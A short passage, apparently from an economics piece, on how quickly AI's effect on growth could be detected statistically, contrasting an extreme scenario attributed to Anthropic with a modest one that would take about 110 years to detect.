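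How soon AI's effect could show up in the statistics depends mostly on how large it is. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by more than 15 percent in a year, which is clearly outside normal variation. In its modest scenario, AI raises growth by 0.4 percentage points. By the same formula, it would take about 110 years to detect that increase in output per hour.
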